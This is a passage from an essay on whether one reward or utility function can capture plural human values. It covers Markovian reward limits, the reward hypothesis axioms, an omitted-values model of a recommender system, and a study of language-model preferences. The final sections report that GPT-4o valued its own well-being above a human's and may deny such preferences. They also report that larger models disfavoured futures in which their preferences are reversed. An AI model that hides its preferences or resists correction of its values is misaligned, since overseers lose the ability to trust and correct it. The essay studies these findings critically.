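The left side is the total reward for the two acceptable results, and the right side is the total for the two unacceptable ones. Since the totals are equal, the acceptable results can't both earn more than either unacceptable one. Discounting the hall doesn't help, because it reduces both sides by the same amount.

Abel and colleagues also wrote an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward for a task in a given environment or shows that none exists. They tested it on sets of 200 random tasks in small simulated environments, and in nearly all the settings some tasks had no suitable reward. They also proved that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

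One way to fix the painting problem is to treat "in the hall, with a red kitchen" and "in the hall, with a blue kitchen" as different situations, so that the reward for the hall can depend on the colour of the kitchen. The example therefore shows that a reward that ignores the past is too limited, but not that the owner's goal needs more than one number. A single utility function can give 1 to every flat whose rooms are different colours and 0 to the others.

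Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, reached similar conclusions about three kinds of task. They showed that one reward can replace several only if the goal is a weighted sum of them, a result they compare to Harsanyi's theorem. A single reward therefore can't express lexical priority, except in trivial cases, or the goal of maximising whichever total is lowest. Caution about risk is also a problem, because a reward that ignores the past can't depend on how much the agent already has. If the value of a total is its square root, for example, going from 0 to 1 adds 1, but going from 9 to 10 adds only about 0.16.

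Their most unusual example is the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". Suppose a cleaning robot works in two houses. The cellar door opens from both sides in the first house but locks behind anyone who goes down in the second. Under the instruction, the robot may enter the cellar only in the first house, but a reward for entering the cellar gives the same number in both. The designer could write a separate reward for each house only if she knew where every one-way door was, and reinforcement learning is meant to let a machine work in places its designer doesn't know. Skalse and Abate proved that no ordinary reward captures such an instruction in every environment. This is a difficulty for designers, though the instruction may serve a single value, such as the owner's convenience.

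Whether a reward can express a task depends on what counts as expressing it. If the task is simply to behave in one particular way, Skalse and Abate say, some reward will nearly always make that behaviour the best. They require a reward that correctly ranks all possible ways of behaving, because training often produces a machine that falls short of the best. A designer who knows only which behaviour is best can't tell whether a robot that spills the soup is worse than one that burns it. Similarly, knowing what is most important is different from having a criterion of importance.

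### When the hypothesis holds

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) ask exactly which goals the hypothesis covers. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories and gambles between them. If the preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, there is a utility function u, and the reward for each step can be the amount by which that step increases u. This makes the hypothesis trivially true, but only if the reward may depend on the whole history. For the painter, the reward would be 0 after the kitchen and 1 or 0 after the hall, depending on both colours.

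To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, which limits how an earlier step can affect preferences about what follows. In terms of utility, it requires

u(t followed by A) − u(t followed by B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Here t is a single step, A and B are ways things might go afterwards, and γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that can differ from step to step. For example, a woman may prefer a concert to an evening of housework by 10 units. If she has just been to the dentist, she may prefer it by only 6, so γ is 0.6 for that visit. But the visit can't make her prefer the housework. The painter's preference does reverse, because a blue hall is better than a red one after a red kitchen but worse after a blue kitchen. No value of γ allows this.

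Bowling and colleagues proved that, given their other assumptions about what goals and rewards are, preferences have a Markov reward exactly when they satisfy all five axioms. They also explain why a strict limit on one value breaks the axioms. Suppose a taxi company wants to make as much money as possible without letting its expected safety margin fall below zero. The table gives invented figures for three plans.

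| Plan | Money | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 20 | −2 |
| C | 0 | 4 |

The company prefers A to B because B is too dangerous. But a coin toss between B and C has an average margin of 1 and earns 10 on average, while a toss between A and C earns only 5 on average. Both tosses are safe enough, so the company prefers the toss between B and C. Mixing C into both plans has reversed its preference, which violates the independence axiom. Some people will conclude that the company's goal is irrational and others that the axiom is too strict, and the theorem doesn't show which conclusion is right.

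It also leaves open whether human goals satisfy the axioms. Bowling and colleagues answer the evidence of human irrationality by separating people's goals from their behaviour, which is fair, since people often fail to do what they intend. But Raz's claim that some careers are incomparable is about what people have reason to want, not mistakes they make in pursuing it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the hypothesis must exclude goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. Even if every human goal did satisfy the axioms, a goal might still reflect many final values, as Vera's utility function does.

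### What happens to the values left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) offers a rough mathematical counterpart to Yudkowsky's claim about omitted values. In its model, a person cares about several features of the world, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. All the features draw on a limited budget. The machine keeps improving its score and has no reason to preserve anything that doesn't contribute to it.

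Their main example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the machine maximises only revenue plus engagement. With starting figures that we can choose for ourselves, and with 0 as the lowest possible amount of anything, it might go like this:

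| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Machine's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The machine does some good at first, because the designers had too little revenue and engagement. After the halfway point, its score keeps rising while the total falls, so anyone watching only the score would think things were still improving.

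Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles down, every omitted feature ends up at its minimum. If any diversity remained, the machine could give it up and use the budget for more revenue. They also give a condition under which total value must eventually fall below any level, however low, provided the omitted features can fall far enough. Roughly, the condition is that a given level of value can't be maintained with an extreme amount of anything. Suppose a machine can always add an hour of work to someone's life by removing an hour with his family. If the hours are worth the same and their values add up, nothing is lost. But if each extra hour of work is worth less than the last, and each lost hour with his family is a greater loss than the one before, he ends up far worse off.

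This gives *Value is Fragile* some support, but not enough to justify its most dramatic sentences. In the table, the omission loses about 30 per cent of the best possible total, rather than nearly all of it. If the four values were multiplied together, the total would fall to zero. The outcome also depends on how long the machine continues. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest treating the objective as something people revise, and here people could replace it at the halfway point or switch the machine off.

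The model assumes that people care about several features, so it isn't evidence that they have several final values. A hedonist could treat all four features as sources of pleasure. She would then have one final value but the same problem, since a machine that counted only the pleasure from advertising and clicks would ignore the rest. She would still have to find a way to measure all the pleasure.

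### Whether a language model has a utility function

A machine can end up with values that its designers didn't write down. A language model, which learns to produce text from a vast number of examples, may give consistent answers about what it prefers even though nobody gave it a list of preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether such answers fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which one each model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They swapped the order of the options in case a model favoured whichever came first.

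They then looked for numbers that would predict the answers. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model chooses x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. If x is ahead by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

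The numbers predicted the answers of larger models better. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences. In the largest ones, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a circle, compared with the 25 per cent expected from tossing a coin for each pair. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

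The largest models' answers were fairly consistent, and in one respect more consistent than those of May's students. These models were available by early 2025, and later ones may differ. It is less clear that the models have values the way people do. Most of the evidence is their answers to questions, and those answers had no consequences. Mazeika and colleagues reply that they could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, which suggests that something inside the models corresponds to the utilities. That is better evidence than the answers alone, though a system can contain information that doesn't guide what it does.

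The design also obscures some information a pluralist would want. With only two permitted answers, a model can't report that two outcomes are incomparable. If it always answered "A", presenting each pair in both orders would make it look exactly indifferent. And a function with a separate number for each of 500 outcomes will fit almost any consistent ranking, whether that ranking reflects one value or fifty.

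Mazeika and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's model GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. They note that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly. To get these exchange rates, they fitted a curve for each good, U(N) = a ln(N) + b, where N is the quantity. On this curve, going from one life to two adds as much utility as going from a million to two million. If the Japanese and American curves have the same a, a rate of ten to one means that the Japanese curve is about 2.3a higher. When a is small, a slight difference in the model's answers therefore produces a large difference in the exchange rate. The bias may well be real, but the ten-to-one figure is less precise than it sounds.

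A commenter on *Fake Utility Functions* worried in 2007 that a machine maximising a fixed function would never willingly change it. Mazeika and colleagues looked for something similar by describing futures in which a model's preferences had been reversed. Larger models tended to rate these futures lower when the reversal was more severe. The researchers say this doesn't show that present models resist being changed, and rating a future low is very different from resisting it.

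The utilities of different models also became more alike as the models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much the same text. If so, the agreement may not support the realist's expectation that careful thinkers will converge on what is really important.

One proposal is to retrain models to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly. In a test that simulated an assembly using profiles drawn from US census data, this reduced political bias, and the effect carried over to new situations. The designer can then rely on the judgement of many citizens instead of deciding by herself what matters most. She still has to decide how to combine their answers, and majority votes could produce a circular ranking.
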